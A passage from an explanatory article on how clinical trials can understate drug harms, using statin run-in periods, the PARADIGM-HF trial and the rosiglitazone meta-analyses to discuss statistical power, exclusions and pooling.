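In the second row, staff miss four-fifths of the cases in both groups. The risk ratio stays at 2.0 but becomes less precise, as it does when an article omits the same share of cases from each group, and power falls from 95% to about 30%. The risk difference shrinks to a fifth of its true size, so a doctor would think the drug harms 3 patients in 100 when it harms 15. This can happen even if staff treat both groups identically and record every complaint.

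The checklist in the third row finds every real case but also picks up minor complaints unrelated to the drug, which reduce the risk difference from 15 points to 9 and pull the risk ratio towards 1. The checklist still has more power than waiting for complaints, but if 60% of the unaffected people had a minor complaint, its power would fall to about 25% and waiting would be slightly better.

The example assumes that staff miss the same share of cases in each group. If people on the drug talked to staff more often because of other side effects, staff might hear about one case in three on the drug and one in five on placebo. They would then record 20 cases on the drug and 6 on placebo, and the risk ratio would rise to 3.3. If patients on the drug were less likely than those on placebo to report problems, the trial would understate the ratio as well as the difference.

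Real trials give mixed results, as the example suggests they would. Allen and colleagues describe three in which a checklist showed a significant difference between treatments and an open question did not. In a trial of two blood pressure drugs, however, a difference in ankle swelling was significant only with the open question. Wernicke and colleagues (2005) analyzed several trials and found that the ratio between drug and placebo tended to be larger for events that patients volunteered, but the checklist produced nine significant differences and the open question five. This matches the trade-off in the table, where the checklist lowers the risk ratio but increases power.

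Asking patients directly is therefore most useful for a symptom that they seldom volunteer and that is uncommon without the drug. It should help more with difficulty reaching orgasm than with loss of desire. In the Spanish study, SSRIs were associated with delayed orgasm about as often as with loss of desire, but Montejo and colleagues estimated that only 15% to 20% of depressed patients have orgasm problems before treatment. Many people have tiredness or headaches anyway, so a yes-or-no question about them will mostly add noise. Staff can reduce the noise by asking the same questions before treatment, counting only symptoms that are new or worse, and recording how severe they are.

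Thorough questioning also takes time. Allen and colleagues describe one questionnaire with 252 items, and a study of children in which 74% of clinicians thought a detailed review of symptoms took too long. They suggest combining open and specific questions. A sponsor that already suspects a particular harm could add a few questions about it without taking much more time.

Some harms may also continue after a trial ends. *Post-SSRI sexual dysfunction* (Healy and Mangin, 2024) describes patients whose sexual function did not recover after they stopped taking an SSRI. Healy and Mangin acknowledge that nobody knows how common the condition is, partly because patients may not connect the problem with a drug they no longer take. Trials that stop collecting data when treatment ends cannot measure how common it is.

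## Statins: run-in periods, excluded patients and a disputed side effect

Even with careful questioning, a trial can detect side effects only in the people who take part. If a sponsor keeps out the people a drug is most likely to harm, or removes them before randomization, the harm will look rarer than it is in ordinary patients. Millions of people take statins to lower their cholesterol and prevent heart attacks and strokes. Many complain of muscle pain, but trials found it hardly more common on statins than on placebo. Critics said the trials had left out susceptible patients in these ways, though later evidence mostly supported the trials.

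### The run-in of the Heart Protection Study

The Heart Protection Study, coordinated from Oxford University, tested the statin simvastatin in British people at high risk of heart attacks and strokes. *Effects of simvastatin 40 mg daily on muscle and liver adverse effects* (2009) describes the trial's run-in, a phase before randomization in which participants took placebo for four weeks and then simvastatin for four to six weeks. The researchers did not randomize people who felt they had side effects, seemed to be missing tablets or wanted to leave.

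The study screened 63,603 people, of whom 32,145 entered the run-in and 20,536 reached randomization. The other 11,609 people in the run-in, or 36%, dropped out before randomization. The table gives the main reasons, and some people had more than one.

| Reason for leaving the run-in | People |
|---|---|
| Own wishes, or doubts about long-term tablet-taking | 4,694 |
| Missed the randomization appointment without explanation | 3,129 |
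| A doctor's advice, usually because the patient needed a cholesterol drug anyway | 1,400 |
| Results of the screening blood test | 1,132 |
| Other adverse events, mostly minor | 571 |
| New unexplained muscle symptoms | 531 |

The 531 people with muscle symptoms were 2.2% of those who came to the randomization appointment. Simvastatin probably caused few of these cases, because about 6% of participants in both the simvastatin and placebo groups reported such symptoms at each later visit.

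A comparison of the run-in's two phases shows little sign that simvastatin made people drop out. Among people who cancelled their appointment, 193 reported minor adverse events during the placebo phase and 217 during the simvastatin phase, while 854 and 848 respectively simply wanted to leave. The simvastatin phase was at least as long as the placebo phase and also included late reports of events that had begun on placebo, which could explain some of the difference. However, some of the 3,129 people who never explained their absence may have felt ill.

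### What a run-in does to the harm rate

Suppose 10,000 people volunteer for a trial of a drug that gives 1,000 of them muscle pain within weeks. Another 5% have muscle pain whatever they take. The sponsor can randomize everyone, or it can first give everyone the drug, remove 800 of the 1,000 people it harms, and then randomize the rest.

| Design (invented data) | People per group | Muscle pain on drug | Muscle pain on placebo | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
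|---|---|---|---|---|
| No run-in | 5,000 | 725 (14.5%) | 250 (5.0%) | 2.9 (2.5 to 3.3) |
| Run-in on the drug | 4,600 | 325 (7.1%) | 230 (5.0%) | 1.4 (1.2 to 1.7) |

The run-in reduces the excess from 9.5 people in 100 to about 2. The lower figure is correct for people who have already tolerated the drug for a few weeks, but a doctor starting a new patient on it needs the higher one. A placebo run-in would not have this effect, because nobody would have taken the drug yet. A short run-in on the drug also would not hide a harm that takes a year to develop.

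Run-ins also have a good scientific purpose. *Streamlined mail-based methods for large randomised trials* describes ASCEND, a trial conducted by post, in which more than 40% of the eligible people who entered a placebo run-in were never randomized. Most of them were unwilling to continue or did not return their questionnaires. If 40% of a drug group never take their tablets, the difference between the groups shrinks to 60% of its true size, and the trial needs almost three times as many people for the same power. Harms are diluted in the same way as benefits, so excluding people who are unlikely to take their tablets can make a harm easier to detect.

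According to *Guideline for the Measurement, Analysis and Reporting of Medication Adherence*, about 5% of randomized trials have a run-in. *Medication adherence during the run‐in phase of clinical trials* reviewed 34 trials with run-ins, 33 of them sponsored by drug companies, and found no main purpose given for the run-in in 15 of the 34.

### Side effects during the run-in of PARADIGM-HF

In PARADIGM-HF, the run-in used the tested drug and removed people because of side effects. Novartis paid for the trial, which compared its heart failure drug sacubitril/valsartan with enalapril, an older drug that reduces deaths. *Angiotensin–Neprilysin Inhibition versus Enalapril in Heart Failure* (McMurray, Packer and colleagues, 2014) reported how many people left in each phase.

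| Run-in phase | Median length | People who started | People who left | Left because of an adverse event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enalapril | 15 days | 10,513 | 1,102 | 591 (5.6%) |
| Sacubitril/valsartan | 29 days | 9,419 | 977 | 547 (5.8%) |

If people with abnormal test results are included, 12% of those who entered the run-in left because of adverse events, in roughly six weeks. After randomization, 10.7% of the sacubitril/valsartan group and 12.3% of the enalapril group stopped treatment for that reason, over a median of 27 months. About the same share of patients therefore dropped out over side effects in the first six weeks as in the following two years. McMurray and colleagues published these figures, but a doctor who looked only at the randomized groups would underestimate how many new patients would have trouble with the drug.

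They argued that their results apply to a broad range of patients because "only" 12% left in this way. But patients with lower blood pressure, weaker kidneys or more severe heart failure were more likely to fail the run-in, according to the review *Neprilysin Inhibitors in Heart Failure*.

The run-in made little difference to the reported rate of low blood pressure. *Ten years real-world experience with sacubitril/valsartan in patients with heart failure* reports that 228 people had low blood pressure during the sacubitril/valsartan phase of the run-in, and about half of them stopped treatment. After randomization, 14.0% of patients on sacubitril/valsartan had symptoms of low blood pressure, compared with 9.2% on enalapril. Including those who stopped would raise the 14.0% to only about 15%.

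McMurray and colleagues also pointed out that enalapril caused about as many withdrawals in 15 days as sacubitril/valsartan did in 29. This comparison is unfair to enalapril, because patients who could tolerate neither drug had already left when the second phase began, and because sacubitril/valsartan was started at half dose.

There was a good reason for the run-in. Many heart failure patients take too little enalapril in ordinary practice, and comparing the new drug with such low doses would have made it look better than it was. The run-in ensured that patients could take the enalapril dose that earlier trials had shown to reduce deaths.

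Run-ins do not seem to hide harms in general, but the evidence is imprecise. Murphy, O'Donnell and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of a Run‐In Period on Estimated Treatment Effects*, compared 66 trials of heart and circulation drugs that had run-ins with 111 that did not. The risk ratio for stopping treatment because of adverse events was 1.22 with a run-in and 1.19 without. In a comparison of matched trials, the ratio was 5% higher in those with run-ins, but the confidence interval ran from 15% lower to 29% higher. Some of the run-ins used a placebo, which cannot remove people who tolerate the drug badly, so the average may understate the effect of run-ins like the one in PARADIGM-HF.

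### Exclusions, follow-up and comparison drugs

Entry rules can keep vulnerable people out of a trial before the run-in starts. The Heart Protection Study accepted people aged 40 to 80 but excluded those with severe kidney disease, chronic liver disease or muscle problems, and those taking certain drugs that increase the risk of muscle damage when combined with statins. These rules protect participants, but they also lower the rate of harm that the trial measures.

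The study's cases of myopathy, a rare form of muscle damage, suggest how much such rules matter. Ten people on simvastatin and four on placebo developed it. Before learning who had taken what, doctors attributed seven of the ten simvastatin cases to the treatment. Four of those seven patients were taking erythromycin or verapamil, which slow the breakdown of simvastatin, and a fifth had chronic kidney failure. Myopathy is therefore probably more common when doctors prescribe simvastatin to people the study would have excluded.

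Such limits are common in the large statin trials. Reith, Baigent and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of statin therapy on muscle symptoms*, combined data from 19 placebo-controlled trials with 123,940 participants in total. Only 28% of the participants were women, and the average age was above 72 in only one trial. All the trials excluded people with a known serious reaction to a statin, and many tried to exclude people with milder sensitivity. This last exclusion probably removed few people, because most of the trials enrolled participants before statins were in common use.

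Patients may take a statin for decades, but median follow-up in these trials ranged from 1.9 to 5.9 years. Longer trials cost more and lose more participants. A trial may also end early because the drug works. PARADIGM-HF stopped when the drug's benefit crossed a threshold the researchers had set in advance. Leaving patients on the less effective drug would have been hard to justify, but stopping also ended the randomized comparison of harms.

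The choice of comparison drug can also hide a harm, as the dispute over naproxen in VIGOR showed. PARADIGM-HF compared sacubitril/valsartan with enalapril, because a placebo group would have gone without a drug that saves lives. But the main safety worry about sacubitril/valsartan was angioedema, a swelling under the skin that may block the airway, and enalapril can also cause it. The trial confirmed 19 cases on the new drug and 10 on enalapril, a risk ratio of 1.9 with a confidence interval of about 0.9 to 4.1. McMurray and colleagues concluded that the new drug did not increase the risk of serious angioedema, but only four patients went to hospital with it, three on the new drug and one on enalapril. The trial had also excluded people with a history of angioedema. These data cannot rule out a large increase in risk over enalapril, and they don't show how the risk compares with taking neither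 drug.

### The dispute over muscle pain

In 2013, Abramson and colleagues asked in the *BMJ* whether people at low risk of heart disease should take statins. Critics suspected that trial articles had omitted adverse events, that run-in periods had removed people with symptoms, and that the trials had excluded people with other illnesses. Observational studies had linked statins to large increases in muscle complaints, and articles from 2012 and 2013 claimed that about a fifth of patients had side effects.

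The critics were right that nobody had examined all the trial data. The Cholesterol Treatment Trialists' Collaboration, which pools individual participants' records from the large statin trials, had analysed only heart attacks, strokes, deaths and cancers. *Protocol for analyses of adverse event data from randomized controlled trials* (2016) acknowledged that the collaboration had not previously sought data on other outcomes, and set out a plan to collect it.

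The 2022 analysis carried out part of that plan. Over a median of about four years, 27.1% of people on a statin and 26.6% on placebo reported muscle pain or weakness, a rate ratio of 1.03 with a confidence interval of 1.01 to 1.06. (A rate ratio is similar to a risk ratio but accounts for time.) All of the excess occurred in the first year, when the ratio was 1.07 (1.04 to 1.10), or about 11 extra reports per 1,000 people.

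In the first year, there were 107 reports on a statin for every 100 on placebo, so only 7 of the 107, or about one in 15, were due to the drug. For high-intensity treatment, the first-year ratio was 1.11 and the share was about one in ten. Reith and colleagues also confirmed that statins increase the risk of myopathy, which affected 0.08% of people on a statin and 0.04% on placebo.

These results answered most of the objections. The full records gave no evidence that omissions from the published articles had seriously biased earlier estimates. The first-year ratio did not appear to differ between trials with a run-in on the drug, a run-in on placebo and no run-in. It was also similar in trials that enrolled only people with diabetes, heart failure or kidney failure. Comparisons between trials have limited statistical power, though, and the trialists added the run-in comparison after the fact.

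The Heart Protection Study provides a rough upper bound. Even if simvastatin had caused all 531 cases of muscle symptoms in the run-in (2.2%), adding them to the later excess of about 1.1% would give about 3%. That is far below a fifth, although the bound is less secure because some people left without giving a reason.

### Statin and placebo in the same person

Many patients blame statins for their muscle pain, and they might do so even if the drugs caused very little of it. Muscle pain is common in older people, and someone who has just started taking a statin will naturally suspect it. Expecting a side effect can also produce symptoms or make people notice them more, which is known as the nocebo effect.

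An earlier study of ASCOT-LLA, one of the 19 trials, supports this explanation. Gupta and colleagues (2017) found no excess of muscle complaints on the statin while participants did not know what they were taking, but they did find one in a later phase, when participants knew. However, people in that phase were not randomly assigned to take a statin, so those who chose to may have differed from those who did not.

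Two trials tested the explanation in patients who had had symptoms on a statin. Both were n-of-1 trials, which give each person the treatments in random order and compare the results within that person. *Side Effect Patterns in a Crossover Trial* reports on SAMSON, which enrolled 60 people who had given up statins after trying a median of two. Over a year, they spent four months on atorvastatin, four on placebo and four without tablets, and rated their symptoms every day from 0 to 100. The average score was 16.3 on the statin, 15.4 on placebo and 8.0 without tablets. Taking a tablet made people feel worse, but about 90% of the increase in symptoms on the statin also occurred on placebo.

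StatinWISE, reported in *Statin treatment and muscle symptoms* (Herrett, Williamson and colleagues, 2021), was larger and dealt specifically with muscle symptoms. It enrolled 200 people who had stopped a statin, or were thinking of stopping, because of such symptoms. Participants were to take either atorvastatin or placebo in each of six two-month periods. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average muscle symptom score was 0.11 points lower on the statin, with a confidence interval from 0.36 lower to 0.14 higher. Intolerable muscle symptoms led 18 people to withdraw during a statin period and 13 during a placebo period.

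These trials are the best answer to the objection about run-ins, because they enrolled the kind of patient a run-in might remove. They do not rule out that statins cause muscle pain in some people. If a statin raised the score by two points in one person in 15 and had no effect on the rest, the average would rise by only 0.13, which is within StatinWISE's confidence interval. The n-of-1 results are therefore consistent with the trialists' estimate that the drug causes a small share of the complaints.

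Overstating a harm can also hurt patients. Researchers who studied British prescriptions after the claims of 2012 and 2013 estimated that more than 200,000 people stopped taking statins within six months. They calculated that this could cause 2,000 to 6,000 avoidable heart attacks, strokes and similar events over the next decade, depending on how many people restarted. The link to the claims is plausible but uncertain, because other things may also have changed during those months.

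### What remains of the objections

The critics' objection about data collection is still partly valid. In the first year, the share of participants with muscle symptoms ranged from 1.0% in one trial to 60.5% in another, largely because investigators asked about them much more actively in some trials than in others. The ratio of cases on statins to cases on placebo did not seem to depend on this share, but the number of extra cases does. A 7% increase adds less than one case per 1,000 people in the trial with the fewest reports and about 40 per 1,000 in the trial with the most. The trialists' figure of 11 per 1,000 is an average across trials that used very different methods, and the true number could be several times higher, though still much lower than a fifth of patients.

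The data on other side effects are weaker. In *Assessment of adverse effects attributed to statin therapy in product labels*, Reith, Blackwell and colleagues (2026) tested 66 further side effects listed in the official product information for five statins. They found no statistically significant excess for 62 of them, including memory loss, depression, poor sleep and sexual dysfunction. The other four were two groups of abnormal liver tests, changes in the urine, and fluid swelling (oedema). The urine changes and oedema were no more common on intensive treatment than on milder treatment, so the statin may not be the cause. The trialists called on regulators to revise the labels.

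Four of the 19 placebo-controlled trials, with 38% of the participants, recorded mainly serious adverse events, though three of them also recorded a few selected others. In one of the four, the Heart Protection Study, researchers asked everyone about muscle pain at each visit but recorded other minor complaints only if they made someone stop taking the tablets. If a man became impotent on simvastatin but kept taking it, his impotence would not appear in the data. Even in trials that recorded every reported event, many men would probably not have mentioned impotence, as the antidepressant studies showed.

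Missed cases and the correction for testing 66 outcomes at once both reduced the power of the 2026 analysis. Before that correction, the pooled trials had about an 80% chance of detecting a 9% increase in an event that affects 1% of people a year, and much less power for rarer events. "No significant excess" is therefore strong evidence against a large effect on a common, well-recorded problem, but weak evidence about a rare or embarrassing one.

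However, the same trials showed a 7% increase in muscle complaints and a moderate increase in diabetes, so their data were good enough to detect some small harms.

Outsiders cannot easily check the analyses. The trialists' collaboration was funded by a heart charity and public research bodies, but it includes many of the people who ran the trials and is based at Oxford, like the Heart Protection Study. It received the individual records on condition that it not share them, so a critic would have to ask the owners of each trial's data separately. Giving outsiders the kind of access they had to the Study 329 records would be useful even if they confirmed all of the trialists' conclusions, because those conclusions would then be more convincing.

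## Rosiglitazone: what small trials without a significant harm can show

The statin trialists could detect a 7% increase in muscle complaints because their trials had more than 120,000 participants. Companies test most new drugs on far fewer people before selling them, so a report of no significant difference in heart attacks is weak reassurance. Doctors may still read it as evidence that there is no difference.

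Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, warned doctors against reading a non-significant result as proof of no difference. One of their examples is a trial that compared the drug octreotide with injections into the bleeding veins of the gullet. The researchers calculated that they needed 1,800 patients, but they enrolled 100. With that number, the trial had only a 5% chance of a significant result even if the difference they were looking for was real. They still concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although the confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

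The diabetes drug rosiglitazone is the best-known example of this problem involving a harm. GSK, the company behind Study 329, began selling it as Avandia in 1999. Dozens of trials of the drug each had too few heart attacks to be informative alone, and the dispute began when outsiders combined the results.

### No events in 300 people

Suppose 300 people take a new drug and none of them has a heart attack. If the true risk were 1%, each person would have a 99% chance of avoiding one, and the chance that all 300 did would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. A true risk of 1% is therefore just compatible with the result, by the usual 95% standard.

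Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, show that if none of *n* people has an event, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the event's rate is about 3/*n*, provided *n* is above 30. They wrote for surgeons who claimed that nobody had died in their series of operations. A surgeon with 100 operations and no deaths can rule out only a death rate above about 3%.

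These are realistic numbers for a new drug. ICH's guideline on drugs for long-term use sets a minimum of 1,000 to 1,500 people in total, of whom 300 must take the drug for at least six months and 100 for a year. According to *Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines*, about 80% of new long-term medicines in the European Union met these minimums. If a harm appears only after a year of treatment and affects 2% of patients, there is about a 13% chance that none of the 100 will have it.

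### A doubled risk in 300 people per group

Suppose 1% of people on placebo have a heart attack during a trial, and the drug doubles that risk to 2%. A trial with 300 people in each group would then have, on average, three heart attacks on placebo and six on the drug.

The true difference is one percentage point. Its standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves the result, is the square root of (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98) / 300, or about 0.99 points. To be significant at the 5% level, the observed difference has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. The true difference is only about one standard error, so the result is significant only if chance raises the observed difference by about one more, which happens in about 17% of such trials. An exact test, which is more reliable with so few events, would detect the difference only about half as often.

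For 80% power, the true difference has to be 2.8 standard errors, so the standard error must shrink to about 0.36 points. Because the standard error falls only with the square root of the number of people, the trial needs about 2,300 people per group, almost eight times as many. The same arithmetic applies to small trials of AI assistance, which a later section discusses.

### How pooling recovers the signal

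Pooling trials, as Jüni and colleagues did for rofecoxib, is called meta-analysis. The next table shows what happens if a sponsor runs eight of the small trials described above and someone pools them.

| Invented data | Heart attacks on drug | Heart attacks on placebo | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trial, 300 people per group | 6 | 3 | 2.0 (0.5 to 7.9) | about 17% |
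| Eight such trials, 2,400 people per group | 48 | 24 | 2.0 (1.2 to 3.3) | about 80% |

On average, only one or two of the eight trials would show a significant increase, and there is more than a one in five chance that none would. A reviewer who only counted significant results would probably decide that the drug was safe. Altman and Bland describe a real case in which the effect was a benefit rather than a harm. Only five of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack had a significant result, but all 24 together showed that the drugs reduced deaths by 22%. Doctors were slow to recognize the value of streptokinase, the main drug in those trials, because most of the results were not significant.

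To pool trials, an analyst compares the drug with the control inside each trial, which preserves the randomization, and then averages the comparisons, giving more weight to trials with more events. For rosiglitazone, the choice between this method and adding up all the patients as if they had been in one big trial determined whether the drug looked harmful at all.

### The 42 trials

The FDA approved rosiglitazone because it lowered blood glucose. Heart and circulatory diseases account for more than 65% of deaths among people with diabetes, but the early trials were too small to show whether the drug caused heart disease or prevented the complications of diabetes. In *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction and Death*, Nissen and Wolski (2007) used public summaries of trials to try to find out whether it caused heart disease. Nissen was the heart specialist who had sat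 on the FDA's panel for rofecoxib.

They screened 116 trials and found 48 that lasted more than 24 weeks and had a suitable comparison group. Six had recorded no heart attacks or cardiovascular deaths, which left 42. Documents on the FDA's website covered five of these trials. Another 35 came from a registry on GSK's website, and 26 of those had never appeared in a journal. The last two were large published trials: DREAM, which tested whether rosiglitazone could prevent diabetes, and ADOPT, which tested how long it kept blood glucose under control.

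| Outcome in the 42 trials | Rosiglitazone (15,560 people) | Comparison groups (12,283 people) | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 86 | 72 | 1.43 (1.03 to 1.98) |
| Death from cardiovascular causes | 39 | 22 | 1.64 (0.98 to 2.74) |

The odds of an event are the number of people who have it divided by the number who do not. For events as rare as these, an odds ratio is almost the same as a risk ratio.

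The raw totals for heart attacks are misleading. They give a risk of 0.55% on rosiglitazone and 0.59% in the comparison groups, so the drug looks slightly protective. This happens because the trials differed in length and in how they divided their patients. ADOPT was a long trial, which gave heart attacks more time to occur, and it had twice as many people in its comparison groups as on rosiglitazone. In the 35 registry trials, many of them short, most people took rosiglitazone. The combined comparison groups therefore contain a larger share of people followed for years. Comparing patients only with others in the same trial removes this distortion and shows a 43% increase with rosiglitazone.

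The odds ratio was similar when Nissen and Wolski compared rosiglitazone only with placebo. That made it unlikely that the other diabetes drugs had protected the heart, as Merck had suggested naproxen did in VIGOR. Rosiglitazone also raised LDL cholesterol, a risk factor for heart attacks, and could cause fluid retention and heart failure, so a harmful effect was plausible. But Nissen and Wolski acknowledged that reclassifying a few events could change their result, and they called on GSK to give independent researchers the patient records.

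### Objections to the pooled result

The lower limit for heart attacks was 1.03, so the result was barely significant. By a rough calculation, it would not have been significant if three of the 86 heart attacks on rosiglitazone had been something else. Diamond, Bax and Kaul (2007) tried other methods in *Uncertain Effects of Rosiglitazone on the Risk for Myocardial Infarction* and got lower odds ratios that were not significant. They also faulted Nissen and Wolski for leaving out relevant trials and for not testing how much the result depended on their choices, according to HealthDay's *Researchers Fault Recent Meta-Analysis on Rosiglitazone*.

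Trials with no events were part of this disagreement. An odds ratio for such a trial would require dividing zero by zero, so the usual methods drop it. A critic would say this removes the most reassuring trials. Friedrich, Beyene and Adhikari (2009), in *Rosiglitazone*, found 12 eligible trials with no heart attacks or cardiovascular deaths, twice as many as Nissen and Wolski had excluded. They added these trials to the original 42 and calculated the difference in risk instead of the ratio, because the difference can be calculated for a trial with no events. The increase in heart attacks was then just short of significance (p = 0.06), and the increase in deaths was further from it (p = 0.16).

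This objection is only partly right. A trial with no heart attacks is evidence that they were rare among its patients, which helps in estimating how many people the drug harms. But it provides almost no information about whether the drug raises the risk. If rosiglitazone doubled a risk of 0.1%, more than half of all trials with 200 people per group would have no heart attacks. Adding many such trials brings the average difference in risk closer to zero whether or not the drug is dangerous.

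Several of the methods that made the risk look smaller also have a known bias. When only one group in a trial has any events, they add half an imaginary event to each cell of the trial's table so that a ratio can be calculated. These additions strongly influence the result because there are so few real events, and simulations cited by Friedrich and colleagues show that common versions of the method underestimate the effect. Versions designed to avoid this bias gave results close to those of Nissen and Wolski.

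In some of the 42 trials, the comparison group took another diabetes drug, so the groups differed in more than rosiglitazone. Friedrich and colleagues also ran an analysis using only comparisons in which all other treatment was the same. The odds ratios rose, and both heart attacks (p = 0.01) and cardiovascular deaths (p = 0.03) were significantly more common on rosiglitazone. For these comparisons, they estimated the extra risk of a heart attack at 0.21 percentage points, or one additional heart attack for every 476 people treated, with a confidence interval from one in 244 to one in 10,000.

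Whether the increase in heart attacks is significant therefore depends on reasonable choices about the analysis, but nearly all the estimates were above 1. A critic who shows that the increase is not quite significant has weakened the case against rosiglitazone without showing that it is safe. Concluding that it is safe would repeat the mistake that Altman and Bland described, with pooled data instead of a single trial.

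A single case can also make a result significant. PROactive, a trial of the related drug pioglitazone discussed in Singh and Loke's *Drug safety assessment in clinical trials* (2012), recorded 14 bladder tumours on the drug and six on placebo. Those counts give a risk ratio of 2.4, with a confidence interval of about 0.9 to 6.1. One of the placebo tumours was benign, and excluding it gives a ratio of 2.8 and an interval of 1.02 to 7.85. Singh and Loke call this conclusive proof, which is too strong for a result that depends on one tumour.

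The quality of the heart attack data was also uncertain. Adjudication means that independent experts check each reported event against a fixed definition, preferably without knowing which treatment the patient took. Of the 42 trials, only DREAM described adjudicating its heart attacks and deaths. The others relied on the diagnoses in their adverse event tables, and Nissen and Wolski did not have the definitions used. But in a double-blind trial, false heart attacks should be about equally common in both groups, so they would make a harm harder to detect, as unrelated complaints on a checklist do.

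Unequal follow-up could have exaggerated the apparent risk of heart attack from rosiglitazone. *Bayesian Random-Effects Meta-Analysis of Aggregate Data on Clinical Events* describes 54 rosiglitazone trials whose results the FDA received in 2010. In 66% of them, a larger share of the comparison group than of the rosiglitazone group left early. If staff stopped recording events when patients left, they had more time to record heart attacks in the rosiglitazone group. Correcting for this requires the date of each event and each withdrawal, which the public summaries did not contain.

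These difficulties affect many safety reviews. *Exact Inference for Random Effects Meta-Analyses for Small, Sparse Data* cites a survey of 500 systematic reviews in which half of the drug safety meta-analyses included an outcome that affected fewer than 5% of people.

### RECORD

GSK was already running a trial designed to study heart disease. Several early trials had shown more cardiovascular events on rosiglitazone than on placebo, and in 2000 European regulators asked for a long-term study, according to *Thiazolidinediones*, a review of this class of drugs. That study, RECORD, enrolled 4,447 people already taking metformin or a sulfonylurea, two older kinds of diabetes drug. Half added rosiglitazone, and the rest took metformin and a sulfonylurea together. The trial was open-label, meaning that patients and doctors knew which drugs each patient was taking.

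Soon after Nissen and Wolski's article appeared, the researchers published an unplanned early look at their data, *Rosiglitazone Evaluated for Cardiovascular Outcomes* (2007). Heart failure was about twice as common on rosiglitazone (hazard ratio 2.15, confidence interval 1.30 to 3.57). A hazard ratio is like a risk ratio but accounts for when events happen. The researchers described their heart attack data as insufficient. David Nathan, a diabetes specialist, wrote in an accompanying editorial that the analysis "fails to provide exculpatory evidence", as Managed Healthcare Executive reported. That July, the FDA's advisers voted 20 to 3 that the evidence pointed to an increased risk, and the agency added a boxed warning about reduced blood flow to the heart.

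The final results came in 2009, after an average follow-up of five and a half years. For the main outcome, death or a hospital stay from cardiovascular causes, *Cardiovascular safety of non-insulin pharmacotherapy for type 2 diabetes* gives a hazard ratio of 0.99 (confidence interval 0.85 to 1.16). RECORD was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a treatment is worse than another by more than a preset margin, and rosiglitazone passed on this outcome. The result for heart attacks alone was much less precise.

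| Evidence on heart attacks | Ratio, rosiglitazone v comparison (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Nissen and Wolski, 42 trials | 1.43 (1.03 to 1.98) |
| The 42 trials plus RECORD's interim data | 1.35 (1.04 to 1.75) |
| RECORD alone, final results | 1.14 (0.80 to 1.63) |

RECORD's confidence interval for heart attacks is consistent with no effect, but also with the 43% increase that Nissen and Wolski had estimated. The sponsor's large trial therefore had not settled whether rosiglitazone raises the risk of heart attacks. It did weaken the evidence that the drug increases cardiovascular deaths. When Friedrich and colleagues added RECORD's interim data to the 42 trials, the odds ratio for cardiovascular death fell from 1.64 to 1.08.

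The reassuring main result also included every kind of cardiovascular hospital stay, which may have diluted an effect on heart attacks. Jüni and colleagues suspected the same problem in Merck's pooled data on rofecoxib. Singh and Loke add that an intention-to-treat analysis can give false reassurance in a trial of this kind, because including people who have stopped taking rosiglitazone makes the groups more alike, and the sponsor wants to show that they are similar. An on-treatment analysis can also hide a harm, as it could in APPROVe, and Singh and Loke recommend looking at both analyses.

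### Restriction and release

In 2010 regulators acted on the pooled trials despite RECORD. Europe withdrew rosiglitazone from the market, and the FDA kept it available under tight restrictions. The FDA also asked for an independent re-examination of RECORD. Experts at the Duke Clinical Research Institute judged the events again and confirmed the original findings, according to *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada*.

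In November 2013 the FDA decided to lift the main restrictions on prescribing and dispensing rosiglitazone. The American College of Cardiology's *FDA Relaxes Prescription, Use Restrictions for Avandia* (2013) quotes the agency as describing its concern as "considerably reduced". The agency added that RECORD did not confirm the earlier signal of heart attacks. This wording was careful, since the re-examination addressed the worry that RECORD's researchers had misjudged events but could not add patients, and so could do little to narrow the wide confidence interval for heart attacks. PACE-CME's *FDA lifts certain safety restrictions on use of diabetes drug rosiglitazone* (2013), a news item for doctors, went further and said that rosiglitazone "is not associated with increased risk of heart attack or death".

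AJMC's *FDA Lifts Avandia Restrictions but Most Find Action Moot* suggests that the decision had little practical effect. GSK welcomed the decision and maintained that the drug was safe and effective when used appropriately, but had not said whether it would market the drug again in the United States.

### The patient records

The outside analysis that Nissen and Wolski had called for appeared 13 years later. GSK had by then begun to share patient-level data, and Wallach, Wang and colleagues analyzed records from 33 trials with 21,156 participants in *Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data* (2020). People on rosiglitazone had a 33% higher risk of a combined outcome of heart attack, heart failure and death, according to Caffrey's *Look at Avandia Data Shows Stronger Link to Heart Problems* (2020). The increase was clearest for heart failure. The evidence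 on heart attacks was weaker and varied with the method, though all the analyses pointed to some increase.

For heart attacks, the estimate from patient records alone was higher than the one that also used summary results from 103 other trials. McDermid (2020), in *Individual patient data analysis firms up rosiglitazone safety verdict*, adds that the records and the published reports of the same trials sometimes differed in the number of events. Wallach and colleagues concluded that safety reviews might need patient records to classify adverse events accurately.

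The discrepancies do not prove that the summaries obscured a harm. A summary lowers the ratio only if it omits a larger share of heart attacks in the rosiglitazone group than in the comparison group, or includes false ones in both. The 103 trials may also have differed from the 33 in their patients or comparison drugs, which could explain the lower estimate even if every count was correct. After 20 years and more than a hundred trials, the increase in heart failure is well established, and an increase in heart attacks is likely but unproven.

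### The 2008 guidance and the burden of proof

The FDA changed its advice for new diabetes drugs long before the dispute over rosiglitazone ended. FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008), a guidance document issued that December, advised sponsors to show that a new drug for type 2 diabetes does not raise cardiovascular risk unacceptably. The sponsor had to calculate the risk ratio for important cardiovascular events, including heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths, and compare the upper limit of its 95% confidence interval with two margins.

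To apply for approval, the sponsor needed an upper limit below 1.8. If the limit was between 1.3 and 1.8, the drug could reach the market, but the sponsor would generally have to run another trial afterwards to bring the limit below 1.3. If it was already below 1.3, the FDA would generally not ask for another heart trial. The FDA also considered the estimate itself, and said that a risk ratio of 1.5, for example, would not be reassuring even with an upper limit below 1.8.

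| Invented result for a new drug: risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | Significant increase? | Position under the 2008 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (0.2 to 4.9) | No | Too imprecise for approval |
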